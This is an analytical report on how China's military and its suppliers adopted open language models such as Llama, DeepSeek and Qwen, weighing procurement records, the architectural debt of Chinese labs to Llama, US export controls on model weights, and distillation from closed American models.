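A team may have cared about something other than a model's scores. A weak model may be good enough for a system that mostly has to pick the right processing steps, and the engineers may have used the one they knew. *MediaGPT* (2023), which describes a Chinese model for the news media, praised LLaMA because researchers could adapt its code and because it needed relatively little computing power. Copying Vicuna's published training method could also have saved a team weeks of trial and error, even if a Chinese model with better scores was available to download.

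Llama may still have been useful even though Chinese substitutes existed, because a model with higher exam scores may be harder to fine-tune or have fewer users who can help when something goes wrong. Meinhardt and colleagues similarly write that people liked DeepSeek's later models because they were free, adaptable and good enough, even when other models performed better.

The Chinese models' terms of use, however, were at least as convenient. According to *Hyacinth6B* (2024), researchers could get ChatGLM3-6B by filling in a questionnaire, and businesses could use it free of charge. Baichuan 2 was also open to researchers and businesses. To get LLaMA-13B, users had to apply to Meta or find a leaked copy, and its licence barred military work.

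Users also had many Chinese models to choose from by the end of the year. *YAYI 2* (2023), a report on another Chinese model, compared it with models from five other Chinese developers, ranging from 13 billion to 72 billion parameters. A military team that found one of them hard to fine-tune could have tried another. Teams still using Llama 2 in late 2024 probably saved some effort by doing so, and those using the 70-billion-parameter version perhaps also got better reasoning.

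## Which models the Chinese military chose from 2025 on

In early 2025 the PLA and its suppliers adopted models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and by 2026 military buyers were asking for several Chinese models at once. DeepSeek had released V3 in December 2024 and R1, which reasons in writing before it answers, in January 2025. Both have open weights, so a supplier could build on them without DeepSeek's help or knowledge.

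Most of the evidence comes from notices inviting companies to bid for PLA contracts. Researchers have counted the notices that mention DeepSeek, but none of the main studies includes a comparable count for Llama.

### How many notices mention DeepSeek

Haver counted over 150 references to DeepSeek in PLA and arms-industry procurement documents by late May 2025. Several references came from the same documents, so there were fewer documents than references, though Haver did not say how many fewer. The earliest document was from February, and most were from March to May. References to Qwen and ChatGLM were much rarer.

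In October 2025, Reuters published a review of hundreds of research papers, patents and procurement records. Its reporters saw a dozen PLA tenders from that year that mentioned DeepSeek and only one that mentioned Qwen. Thirteen tenders are too few to measure each model's share, but the result agrees with Haver's.

The same month, *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) reported dozens of notices in six months that explicitly called for tools built on DeepSeek. Reuters had an early copy but could not verify all of the tenders.

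The platform posts about 25,000 notices a day, or some 4.5 million in six months, but most of them presumably have nothing to do with AI. The dozens of DeepSeek notices are better compared with the PLA's other AI-related requests. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul 2026), a paper for Georgetown's CSET, covers about 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024, or about 2,250 every six months. If the PLA kept up this pace in 2025, fifty DeepSeek notices would be about 2 per cent of its AI requests. Many of the other requests were for things like sensors and robots, which may not need a language model.

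The CSET study can't show the move to DeepSeek because it covers requests only up to the month V3 came out. Probasco and colleagues also did not count requests by technique, since many were too vague or covered several techniques at once. Their study is more useful for interpreting notices. Most of the requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, and none was for a major weapons system, so many were probably for trials.

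A request also doesn't always lead to a purchase. According to Army Recognition's *How Civilian Tech Is Powering China's Army to Rival the US*, an earlier CSET study found 2,857 AI-related award notices for the same two years, less than a third of the number of requests. The awards and requests may not correspond one to one, and a supplier that won an award may not have delivered a working product.

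The totals from these studies should not be added together, because that could count some tenders twice. Haver's study and the one by Probasco and colleagues both describe a request for a language-model system to detect "early signs and related signals" of infectious disease, almost certainly the same tender.

### What military buyers asked for

In April 2026, CSET published a short note on the PLA's purchases of language models, with a fuller study to follow. In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick (2026) had found PLA requests for models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, the speech-technology company iFlytek and others. They gave examples but no count, and said public documents could not support comprehensive claims about what the PLA had adopted.

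The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China give newer examples in a joint report published in November 2026. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) describes the notices in that report. The table's 2025 requests come from McFaul and Bresnick, and the others come from the committees.

| Date of notice | Models requested | Purpose |
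|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Zhipu's GLM | Use on a military office network, with local adaptation |
| March 2025 | DeepSeek and other large models | A range for practising cyber operations, in Anhui province |
| May 2025 | DeepSeek-70B, Qwen-32B | Modelling electromagnetic and infrared characteristics |
| August 2025 | DeepSeek | Translation, document writing, analysis of flight paths and images |
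| January 2026 | Qwen and DeepSeek | Servers for a command information system |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi, MiniMax | Writing software and building AI agents on a network without internet access |
| 2 July 2026 | DeepSeek or Qwen | Medical records and help with clinical decisions |
| 10 July 2026 | DeepSeek | A range for practising cyber operations |

By 2026 some buyers were treating Chinese models as interchangeable. The medical request allowed either DeepSeek or Qwen, and the May project required four model families to work on the same closed network. The PLA could probably replace any one of these models with little trouble, so even DeepSeek may have added little value by then.

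The PLA asked for support for "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration" in both cyber-range notices, which are sixteen months apart. It may have been buying a second range to the same specification, or the first purchase may have failed. According to IANS, the committees did not identify a live operation in which the military had used DeepSeek.

The committees chose examples of military use that also supported their Republican chairmen's case for keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work. The committees also reported that people associated with a PLA cyber intelligence unit had visited Zhipu's headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. They had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the unit and Zhipu, but did not say what the visitors discussed.

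A US State Department spokesperson told Reuters that DeepSeek had "willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations. The tenders are not evidence of that, because a PLA contractor can use DeepSeek's models without the company's cooperation, as the ChatBIT team did with Meta's LLaMA-13B.

### TRS and other suppliers

TRS, which sells open-source intelligence software, is the best-documented case of a military supplier building on DeepSeek. It launched its own language model, Tuotian, in June 2023. According to the company's annual report, which Haver cites, TRS adopted a DeepSeek model as Tuotian's foundation in April 2024.

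TRS then derived nine specialised models from Tuotian, including one for open-source intelligence. The company says this model can search for material, answer analysts' questions, track targets and compile reports. Its listed customers included "multiple defense departments", the PLA National Defense University and the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT).

In March 2025 TRS announced that it had added R1 to Tuotian. The company apparently used R1 to make a strategic simulation model, with suggested uses such as predicting how international crises might escalate and planning joint operations.

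The base model was the easiest part of this product to replace, because TRS could keep its data and customers when a better model came out. TRS claims to have collected more than 500 billion items of data from 196 countries and regions, in over 130 languages, and it added 90 defence customers in 2024.

If the annual report is right, TRS chose DeepSeek eight months before V3 was released, at about the time the ChatBIT paper appeared, so at least one military supplier already thought a Chinese open model was good enough for intelligence work. But Haver does not report what Tuotian ran on before DeepSeek, so TRS may never have used Llama.

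All of this comes from TRS itself. The customer list is fairly credible, because a company has less freedom to invent customers in a report to shareholders than in an advertisement. TRS's claim that DeepSeek greatly improved Tuotian's "practical effectiveness" is much weaker, because Haver reports no measurements to support it.

Shanxi 100 Trust, a private company with 266 employees, won some of the PLA's largest contracts for DeepSeek-based systems. In February 2026 the PLA banned it from military procurement for a year for submitting falsified bidding materials, according to QOSHE's *The Private Firms Powering China's Military AI Push* (2026). The article argues that the number of contracts is therefore a poor guide to what the PLA can do. Because anyone can download DeepSeek, suppliers compete mainly on how fast they can deliver a working system, which may tempt some to overstate their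 abilities.

### Why PLA authors prefer domestic models

Researchers in PLA Unit 96941 wrote that third-party models were unsuitable for classified information, according to Aaj News' *Chinese military used US AI models to train defence systems*. They used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 only to prepare training material for a domestic model, which could then run entirely inside military networks.

This is a good reason to avoid closed models, but not to choose DeepSeek over Llama, since the PLA can run either offline. PLA authors' other reasons better explain the choice of a Chinese model.

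One reason the Chinese military chose DeepSeek is that it suits Chinese hardware. Cheung and Lau report that PLA researchers credit it with making advanced reasoning possible on Huawei's Ascend and Kirin processors, which are less powerful than the best foreign chips. 100 Trust builds its systems mainly on Huawei chips and advertises that the systems use domestic components. Engineers usually have to adapt a model's software before it runs well on a different company's chips, and Chinese suppliers have more reason to do that work for DeepSeek than for Llama.

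But the PLA's laboratories had not given up American chips. Over two years, NUDT and seven universities with a history of defence research filed 35 patent applications that mentioned Nvidia's A100 and 15 that mentioned Huawei's Ascend, according to Reuters. The laboratory that asked for DeepSeek-70B in May 2025 also wanted sixteen Nvidia H100s for its research.

PLA authors also praise DeepSeek for needing little computing power. One NUDT paper claims that DeepSeek's design cuts the energy used in training by about 40 per cent compared with GPT-4-class models, at the same accuracy. Lower training energy would matter more to DeepSeek than to the PLA, which can download the finished model and needs to know how much computing power it takes to run.

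Another paper describes DeepSeek as about one-eighth the size of GPT-4 and therefore able to run on drones. OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size when it released the model, so the comparison must be based on an estimate. If a DeepSeek model did fit on a drone, it could keep working after an enemy jammed the drone's communications.

Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said in May 2025 that their DeepSeek-powered system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a job that would take human planners 48 hours. Reuters could not verify this, and the figures are odd. They imply that planners would spend about 17 seconds on each scenario, far too little for serious planning, and that the system spent about five thousandths of a second, in which a large language model can barely produce a word. Unless the researchers ran many copies of DeepSeek at once, an ordinary simulation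 program probably did most of the assessment.

Domestic models also have political advantages. The Chinese government wants what it calls "algorithmic sovereignty", meaning less dependence on Western technology and more control over important digital systems. Many of the documents that McFaul and Bresnick reviewed required domestic technology. A senior figure at AVIC's Shenyang aircraft institute, who had worked on the J-15 and J-35 fighters, said in 2025 that his team was using DeepSeek. Cheung and Lau think such endorsements from respected engineers carry weight when the PLA decides what to buy.

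Some Chinese security researchers object to American models on ideological grounds. In June 2024, researchers at the police university in Beijing warned that ChatGPT could bring "Western capitalist values" into intelligence work. Haver worries instead that a model trained to follow the Communist Party's ideology may give analysts answers that match what the Party already believes. This could reinforce a tendency to assume the worst of foreign governments and so contribute to miscalculation in a crisis.

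### Doubts within the PLA

Some of the strongest criticism of DeepSeek comes from military authors. Experts at the PLA's Army Artillery and Air Defense Academy wrote that R1 was too large for small autonomous vehicles and aircraft. They thought V3 was more compact, but found that it reasoned less deeply and sometimes produced unstable or high-risk tactical outputs, such as assigning targets too aggressively.

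The size comparison seems to be a mistake, because DeepSeek built R1 on V3 and both have 671 billion parameters. At one byte per parameter, either model takes up 671 gigabytes, which is more than eight 80-gigabyte A100s can hold. A small drone would need one of DeepSeek's much smaller, less capable models. This weakens the claim that the PLA can have DeepSeek's best reasoning on the battlefield without large computers.

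Defence research institutes also reported that DeepSeek's response times varied, that its results were hard to reproduce when the network was under stress, and that the tests were too small to give statistical confidence. Delays are more serious in air defence than in an office, because a target may be gone if a response arrives ten seconds late.

Other authors worried that using open-source software could expose code, leak data or help an adversary manipulate the system. American analysts can download DeepSeek's weights as easily as Chinese analysts can, and can practise deceiving the model long before a war. The PLA would have had the same problem with Llama, so switching to a Chinese model did not remove it.

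Supporters of wide deployment suggested federated verification, watermark tracing and multifactor authentication as safeguards. These might help the PLA detect tampering and control who uses a system, but they would not correct a bad choice of target. Officers would have to catch that by checking the model's advice, and some PLA authors fear that reliance on automated reasoning will weaken human oversight.

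There is little public evidence of how the PLA resolved these doubts. In February 2025, within weeks of R1's release, NORINCO unveiled the P60, an autonomous combat-support vehicle that uses DeepSeek. That left little time to build and test a new control system, so DeepSeek may have had only a small role in the vehicle. Police forces were also piloting DeepSeek, but according to Cheung and Lau they mostly used it for basic tasks such as drafting documents.

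### What became of Llama

Three of the four Llama projects from 2024 came from fields or organisations that were working with DeepSeek a year later.

| Organisation or field | With Llama, 2024 | With DeepSeek, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AVIC's Chengdu aircraft institute | Jamming radar in simulation | Coordinating a simulated swarm, with GPT as well |
| NORINCO | Directing simulated troops | P60 combat-support vehicle |
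| Police | Sorting and summarising reports | Combining case data, writing incident reports, advising officers |

The Chengdu institute is the best comparison because its papers on similar problems were published only eight months apart. The NORINCO and police examples probably involved different teams, which may not have known about the earlier work. The AMS patent application of December 2024 comes closest to being a successor to ChatBIT, and it still mentioned Llama alongside Chinese models.

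Llama may also have remained in use under another name. The laboratory that requested "DeepSeek-70B" for electromagnetic and infrared modelling in May 2025 was probably asking for a Llama model that DeepSeek had trained further. When DeepSeek released R1, it also published several smaller models trained on R1's answers, and it built the 70-billion-parameter one from Meta's Llama 3.3. DeepSeek had released a model of its own in late 2023, but that one has 67 billion parameters, so the name fits it less well.

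This makes any simple count of Chinese and American models less reliable, because anyone counting the PLA's models needs to know the underlying model in each case. The House committees' chairmen want a standard that would let American buyers identify the underlying model when a supplier sells it under another name.

Research papers show such changes late. Cheung (2026), in *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, estimates that Chinese academic and military journals publish work one to two years after researchers do it, so a 2026 paper that uses Llama could reflect a choice made in 2024. Cheung was looking for distillation rather than Llama use, and the American models Cheung names in recent military-linked work are closed ones from OpenAI and Anthropic. Researchers studied these models, attacked them or used them to train other models.

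The early papers about DeepSeek, by contrast, are better evidence of enthusiasm than of use. Several appeared within about six months of R1's release, which left little time for experiments, and some of their titles refer to "prospects" or "future development".

### What the switch proves

The switch shows that the PLA could replace Llama by 2025. Its suppliers had strong Chinese models to build on, and the PLA requested these models for translation, cyber training, command systems and medicine. If Meta had withdrawn every copy of Llama that year, these projects could have gone ahead, except any that depended on a DeepSeek model made from Llama.

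It is harder to tell how completely the PLA switched from Llama to DeepSeek, because the evidence for each model comes from different kinds of records. Llama appears mainly in papers and patent applications, while DeepSeek also appears in purchasing notices. A team that downloads a free model does not need to issue a tender for it, so the ChatBIT project could have left no trace in the procurement records. Suppliers that promote their use of domestic technology also have good reason not to advertise an American base model.

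Probasco and colleagues had no classified documents, so their evidence leaves out secret projects. Those projects could involve better systems or different models than the public notices describe. The notices they used are no longer online, so other researchers can't easily check them. The House Homeland Security Committee's report has a classified annex, so the US government may know more than it has published.

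The PLA's later choices are also weak evidence of how much Llama helped in 2023, because DeepSeek released V3 and R1 well after the ChatBIT team had finished its work. Political pressure would have favoured a Chinese model in 2025 even if Llama had been slightly better.

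## Whether Llama helped Chinese companies build their own models

By 2025 the PLA had good Chinese models to choose from, which seems to support Meta's claim that Llama made little difference. But Meta can't cite those models as proof that the release was harmless if Alibaba or DeepSeek could build theirs only because Meta had published Llama. In that case, an officer who uses DeepSeek still benefits indirectly from Meta's decision.

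Some Chinese researchers have also worried about this dependence. In March 2024, Premier Li Qiang visited the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit research group. Presenters there warned of "a serious lack of self-sufficiency" because most Chinese language models were built on Llama, the South China Morning Post reported. The institute had some reason to stress a weakness that more state support could fix. Counting models this way also gives a student's fine-tuned chatbot the same weight as Alibaba's best work, and "built on" can mean several things.

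### Four kinds of help

A developer can borrow four things from a published model, and they save very different amounts of work.

| What the developer borrows | Work saved | Work left to do | Chinese example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Nearly all the training | Fine-tuning, or more training on Chinese text | Chinese versions of LLaMA and Llama 2 |
| Architecture, the layout of the network | Some design experiments | Gathering data and training from scratch | Yi, DeepSeek's first models |
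| Lessons from papers and code | Some trial and error | Gathering data and training from scratch | Yi's small size and large training text |
| Software tools | Writing programs to train and run models | Everything else | 01.AI's use of Megatron and DeepSpeed |

Only the first of these strictly requires Meta to publish weights. Chinese developers did a lot of it. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, calls them "prolific finetuners" of Western open models. But the Chinese versions of LLaMA and Llama 2 scored well below models that Chinese companies had trained themselves, and military buyers later did not ask for them.

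The first LLaMA paper showed the value of training fairly small models on much more text than was usual, which takes more computing at first but makes the finished model cheaper to run. 01.AI took the same approach with Yi-34B, training it on 3.1 trillion tokens when about one trillion would have made the best use of its computing budget, according to *Yi*. The first LLaMA paper also listed the sources of its training text, though the Llama 2 paper did not.

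Chinese companies also used software tools that Meta had developed before Llama. 01.AI filtered web pages with CCNet, which Facebook researchers had written, and trained its models with Nvidia's Megatron and Microsoft's DeepSpeed. The sample code that DeepSeek published with its first general model loads PyTorch, which also started at Facebook. All of these tools would have been available even if Meta had never released Llama's weights.

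Many outside programmers wrote software tools for Llama, and a new model with the same architecture can use them immediately. For this reason, 01.AI has credited the Llama community with reducing the work of building a model.

### What 01.AI took from Llama

01.AI, AI researcher and investor Kai-Fu Lee's start-up, released Yi-34B in November 2023. A developer on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, soon pointed out that Yi had "exactly" the same structure as Llama, with two tensors renamed, as TechNode (2023) reported. A tensor is a block of numbers inside the model. Renaming one doesn't change the model's answers, but a program written for Llama can no longer find it.

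The company replied that Yi drew on the industry's best public results and its design was based on the proven structure of GPT. It also admitted an oversight in the naming, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese tech unicorn 01.AI admits ‘oversight’ in changing name of AI model*. Hartford, the developer who had raised the matter, saw nothing odd in borrowing an architecture and said that models with the same architecture could have completely different training data.

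The New York Times reported in February 2024 that 01.AI had built its system on Meta's technology. EleutherAI, a research group that trains open models, called this a misreading. A model's architecture specifies the number of layers, the size of the grids of numbers in them, and the calculations that connect them. The numbers themselves come only from training. EleutherAI also traced the main differences between Llama 2 and the Transformer, the 2017 Google design behind nearly all language models, and found that Meta had invented none of them.

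| Feature of Llama 2 | What it does | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU | Slightly improves the calculation inside each layer | Google, 2020 |
| Rotary positional embeddings | Track how far apart two tokens are | Zhuiyi Technology, a Chinese company, 2021 |
| Pre-norm | Reorders the steps so that training is more reliable | Several groups, including Chinese academics with Microsoft Research Asia |
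| Grouped-query attention | Saves memory when the model runs | Google, 2023 |

01.AI could therefore have assembled the same design from published papers, one of them Chinese. EleutherAI perhaps understates Meta's contribution, which was proof that the combination worked at large scale. A laboratory that has to test each alternative itself must pay for a training run every time. Even so, 01.AI reported running extensive architecture experiments of its own before settling on a standard design, so it didn't rely only on Meta's results.

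There is good evidence, beyond 01.AI's own statements, that the company trained Yi from scratch. Yi-34B's layers are 7,168 numbers wide, while those of the nearest Llama models are 6,656 and 8,192, so Meta's weights would not fit. Yi's vocabulary of 64,000 tokens is also twice the size of Llama's. This evidence is weaker for the smaller Yi-6B, which has the same width and number of layers as the smallest Llama, although some of its weight matrices differ in size.

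Training from scratch was expensive. The computing needed grows roughly with the number of parameters times the number of tokens, which makes Yi-34B's training about three-quarters the size of Llama 2 70B's:

$$\frac{34\text{ billion} \times 3.1\text{ trillion}}{70\text{ billion} \times 2\text{ trillion}} \approx 0.75$$

That comes to about 1.3 million hours on A100 chips, or $1.3 million to $2.6 million at one to two dollars an hour. A company that reused Meta's weights would have avoided most of this cost. 01.AI also had to build its own system for filtering Chinese and English text, and Llama's architecture did not help with that.

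### DeepSeek's debt

DeepSeek started in much the same way. It wrote in its first technical report, in January 2024, that the detailed design of its models largely follows LLaMA's. The larger model had 95 layers where Llama 2 70B had 80, and DeepSeek changed how the learning rate fell during training, but an engineer who knew Llama would have recognised nearly everything. According to its model card, DeepSeek trained the model from scratch on two trillion tokens of English and Chinese. Alibaba also wrote in its first Qwen report that it had adopted LLaMA's approach with some modifications.

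DeepSeek moved away from this design within about six months. Its second generation, released in May 2024, introduced two features that V3 kept, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). One is multi-head latent attention, which compresses the detailed record a model normally stores of every earlier token while it writes. Uncompressed, this record takes up a lot of memory in a long text.

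The other is DeepSeek's own form of "mixture of experts", which divides much of each layer into many small parts and sends each token through only a few of them. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion, or 5.5 per cent, for any one token. The Llama models of 2023 and 2024 used all their parameters for every token. DeepSeek made large mixture-of-experts models popular among open developers, though, as Luong notes, it did not invent the technique.

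The smaller models that DeepSeek released with R1 have caused much of the confusion about DeepSeek's use of Llama. The Llama-based ones contain Meta's weights, so DeepSeek did not have to train its own small base models. But DeepSeek trained them on answers from the finished R1, so they gained reasoning skill from R1 and contributed nothing to it.

Only the smaller versions of R1 were built on Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3. A table in Luong's paper wrongly lists R1 itself as built on those models. Meinhardt and colleagues describe this correctly in their Stanford study.

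### The Wynn-Williams testimony

The strongest claims about Llama and DeepSeek came from Sarah Wynn-Williams, the former Facebook policy director. In her statement to the Senate in April 2025, she said Llama had "contributed significantly" to Chinese advances such as DeepSeek. When Senator Hawley asked whether Llama had something to do with DeepSeek, she answered that it was "widely reported" that DeepSeek's model was partly based on Llama, according to Lima-Strong's transcript.

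She went further in her written answers to senators, *Questions for the Record for Sarah Wynn-Williams* (2025), writing that DeepSeek's model and Alibaba's Qwen 3 were both built on Llama and "would not be possible" without it. Her footnote cites only an Amazon post about running the Llama models that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's answers. This is the same mix-up as in Luong's table, and the post is not evidence of how Alibaba made Qwen 3.

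Wynn-Williams added that the Chinese models need about a tenth of the computing power that Llama does. If that is true, it weakens her case, because a model that merely copied Llama would need about as much computing power as Llama. Her claim is partly true, since the first DeepSeek and Qwen models followed Llama's design, but this falls far short of showing that neither company could have built its models without Llama.

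She was better placed to describe what Facebook did before she left in 2017. She wrote that the company had shared expertise with the Chinese Communist Party on data-centre networks, servers with graphics chips and rack designs. At the hearing, she offered senators documents about the company's pitch to Chinese officials. Advice like that could help a country train AI models, but it doesn't depend on Llama. Some of it may have been public, since Facebook shared hardware designs through its Open Compute Project, which she said had five Chinese member companies.

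Meta's spokesman Ryan Daniels said that her testimony was "riddled with false claims", that Zuckerberg's interest in China had long been public, and that Meta does not operate its services there today. The statement, as quoted in Roll Call's *Whistleblower* (2025), does not address Llama or DeepSeek. In its coverage of the hearing, The Hill cited Meta's 2024 argument that Chinese companies were releasing open models as fast as American ones. This does not address the indirect argument, which is about how those companies became able to release such models.

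### What Chinese laboratories could already do

Chinese developers were training very large models before Llama existed. After OpenAI announced the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 in 2020, Chinese teams built even larger models, such as PanGu-α and Yuan 1.0, according to GovAI, an AI governance research group. GLM-130B is better evidence of what Chinese developers could do without Llama, since size alone doesn't make a model good. It came out before LLaMA and was stronger in Chinese, but it needed far more parameters to do as well in English. The most plausible thing Chinese laboratories learned from Meta is how to design small, efficient models.

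Luong's figures, from the research group Epoch AI, show that the number of Chinese open models rose from 32 by 2022 to 337 by 2025, while the American total rose from 213 to 622. The first 32 Chinese models predate Llama, so it can't have influenced them. The tenfold rise came later, but the launch of ChatGPT also prompted Chinese companies to put much more effort into language models, so the timing can't distinguish Meta's influence from OpenAI's.

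How quickly Chinese companies caught up is ambiguous evidence for a similar reason. The Decoder reported 01.AI's results, which showed Yi-34B matching or well ahead of Llama 2 70B less than four months after Llama 2 came out. Meta's publication may have made this possible, or the Chinese engineers may already have been nearly as good as Meta's. Once the Chinese companies had passed Llama, they could learn much less from its weights. Further progress had to come mainly from their own research, other people's papers, or distilling closed American models. Toner (2026) told the Senate there is strong evidence of such distillation.

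### Chinese models as the base for others

Meinhardt and colleagues write that many Chinese laboratories at first built their models on Llama and its architecture. But in September 2025, Alibaba's Qwen overtook Llama as the most downloaded family of language models on Hugging Face, and models derived from Chinese ones made up 63 per cent of all new derivatives there. In the year to August 2025, models from Chinese developers accounted for 17.1 per cent of the site's downloads, and models from American developers for 15.8 per cent.

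The Chinese lead has continued since then. Luong counted more than 100,000 derivatives of Qwen by March 2026, more than for Llama or any other Western family. American companies use Qwen too, including Airbnb, which uses it in its customer-service chatbots. The six most used models on OpenRouter, a service that offers many developers' models, were all Chinese in the week from 30 March to 5 April 2026, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Premier Li Qiang urges faster adoption of industrial AI*. Only about 6 per cent of OpenRouter's users were Chinese developers, so most of the demand probably came from outside China.

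These numbers are rough, because one company can download the same model thousands of times, many derivatives have hardly any users, and OpenRouter covers only a small part of the market and includes closed models. Still, they all support the conclusion that a Chinese company or military supplier that wants a ready-made base model no longer has much reason to start from Llama. American developers can now also learn from Chinese technical reports.

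Whatever help Llama gave in 2023 still counts after the reversal, but it matters less with each new generation of Chinese models. A supplier that fine-tunes a 2026 Qwen model is working with a model several generations newer than the one that borrowed LLaMA's layout.

### How much time Llama saved

Meta used about 5.7 million chip-hours to develop the first LLaMA models, not counting the final training runs. That is nearly eight months on a cluster the size of Baichuan's, and a rough upper limit on the computing time a Chinese company could have saved by copying the design. Such a company could have skipped some of that work, but it would still have had failed runs and experiments with its own data. Most of the design had also appeared in earlier papers.

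It therefore seems plausible that Llama saved a company starting in 2023 one to three months, though this is a judgement rather than a measurement. Small firms that reused the weights saved much more time, but they didn't produce the models that the PLA later adopted. Llama probably saved DeepSeek almost no time directly on V3 and R1, because DeepSeek had replaced the most important parts of the design by then. However, DeepSeek had learned to develop models by working on a Llama-like one, and nobody outside the company can say how much longer it would have needed without it.

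Undisclosed use of Llama is also hard to rule out. A laboratory could have used the weights to filter training text, write training examples or test a method with little compute before a full training run, and left this out of its technical report.

Llama may have influenced Chinese companies more by its example than by its engineering. Its popularity showed that a company could win users and prestige by giving its weights away, which may have encouraged Alibaba and DeepSeek to do the same. In that case, Meta indirectly helped the PLA's suppliers even if Chinese engineers learned nothing from Llama's code. But Zhipu had released GLM-130B before LLaMA, and Meinhardt and colleagues trace the Chinese government's support for open-source AI back to at least 2017, so Chinese companies had other reasons to publish their models.

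## Whether keeping the weights closed would have denied China the capability

Meta relied on a licence to keep Llama out of military hands, but stronger barriers were possible. The US government could have controlled the export of the weights, or Meta could have kept them on its own servers and offered access only through an app or interface, as OpenAI did with GPT-4. Good Chinese models were free to download from mid-2023, so no barrier could have denied the PLA very much after that. Barriers still matter for the months before then, and for any future American model well ahead of China's.

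### Why Meta could not enforce its licence

To enforce a licence, a company has to detect a breach and be able to act on it. A downloaded model sends nothing back to its maker, and the ChatBIT team could train and run its copy on machines Meta could not inspect. A developer can sometimes recognise its model inside another product by asking that product questions, but there is no sign that outsiders could use ChatBIT. The project became known because the researchers published a paper, and a team that published nothing would probably have gone unnoticed.

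Meta also had no effective way to penalise the team, which would still have had a working copy of the model after losing its licence. In an American court, Meta would have struggled to show a financial loss, because it gave the model away. A Chinese court would have been very unlikely to order the Academy of Military Science to stop using it.

The terms of closed models are not much easier to enforce in court. Cheung describes an article in which Han Shuo, a scholar at Xiangtan University, reviewed the terms of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Han judged their bans on using a model's answers to train a rival practically unenforceable, because copyright protects how something is expressed, not what it does. But OpenAI and Anthropic can close a customer's account without going to court, and Meta had no equivalent for Llama.

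### Export controls on weights

Breaking export law can be a crime, so it is more serious than breaching a licence. In January 2025, two months after the ChatBIT reports, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced a control on AI model weights that exempted published ones. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a licence to export the weights of a closed model trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. Officials were to refuse licences for most of the world by default. The rule added no restrictions on using such a model through an app or programming interface.

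The threshold was also far above the Llama models in the Chinese projects. A common estimate of the operations needed for training is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. For LLaMA-13B, that gives:

$$6 \times 13\text{ billion} \times 1\text{ trillion} = 7.8 \times 10^{22}$$

The threshold is almost 1,300 times this figure and about 120 times the figure for Llama 2 70B, so Meta would not have needed a licence under this rule to export either model, even if it had never published the weights.

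BIS reasoned that models below the threshold were already stored around the world and available from foreign developers, so controlling them would not work. It also judged that the best open models were weaker than the best closed ones, and that publishing weights had benefits, such as letting small research groups study safety and small companies build translation software. BIS concluded that these benefits outweighed the risks "for now".

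The first of these reasons is close to Meta's argument that Llama was irrelevant. BIS applied similar reasoning in its rule, exempting any closed model less capable than the best model with published weights, since nobody would have reason to steal it. The comparison included foreign models, so a strong enough release from DeepSeek would have loosened the control on closed American weights.

*The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, calls the control largely symbolic because it exempts Llama, Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen. This seems too harsh, since the rule was meant to protect the most advanced unpublished models from theft and diversion, and it could still do so despite the exemption. But it would have made no difference to ChatBIT, because Llama was exempt.

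The rule was never enforced. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the department announced that it was withdrawing the rule. According to BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), Under Secretary Jeffery Kessler had told officials not to enforce it.

In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which gives Congress legal opinions on agency rules, found that the rule remained legally in effect despite the announcement, because Commerce had not taken the steps needed to rescind it (GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026)). Commerce had drafted a replacement on chip exports but withdrew it in March (CNA's *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports*).

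The formal rescission came in mid-November 2026 as part of a new rule on chips, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). It was due to take effect on publication, which The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) said BIS expected on 19 November. From May 2025 until then, the United States had a control on closed weights but did not enforce it. The control never applied to published weights.

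The leak of LLaMA-13B shows how strict a control on weights would have to be. BIS noted that weights are difficult to contain after even one leak.

### How military-linked researchers used closed models

Keeping a model closed prevents people from downloading it, but developers can still train a weaker "student" model on its outputs, a technique called distillation. Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents in July 2026 and reported that researchers linked to the PLA and other military institutions used distillation widely. Cheung had analysed over 60 of the papers and shared the research with Reuters, which checked the papers and added about two dozen cases. The Reuters and Jamestown accounts therefore overlap heavily, as they did in November 2024.

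In the clearest military example, PLA Unit 96941 used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to train a domestic model so that classified material could stay on military networks. GPT-3.5 wrote summaries of what pieces of software code do, and the domestic model learned from them to write its own. Cheung quotes the unit's finding of "no significant differences" between the two models' summaries in accuracy, completeness or concision.

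Reuters writes that the researchers used GPT-3.5 to process sensitive military source code. That would have exposed the code to OpenAI, which the project was meant to avoid. They more likely sent only shareable code to GPT-3.5 and kept the sensitive code for the domestic model.

Reuters says the unit is based in Beijing and handles military intelligence and cyber warfare, while Cheung writes that it may be part of the Rocket Force, the PLA's missile service, because that service's unit numbers begin with 96. Both could be right, since a missile force also needs intelligence and cyber staff.

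Researchers at the North University of China, which has close links to the weapons industry, used Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to write training examples for a program that classifies text. They proposed using the program for social media monitoring and content moderation, so the project had more to do with surveillance and censorship than with war. Anthropic told Reuters that it does not offer commercial access to Claude in China, and that distilled models may lose the original's safeguards. Losing safeguards matters less for a program that only labels posts, because it can't explain how to build a weapon, though it could still help a censor.

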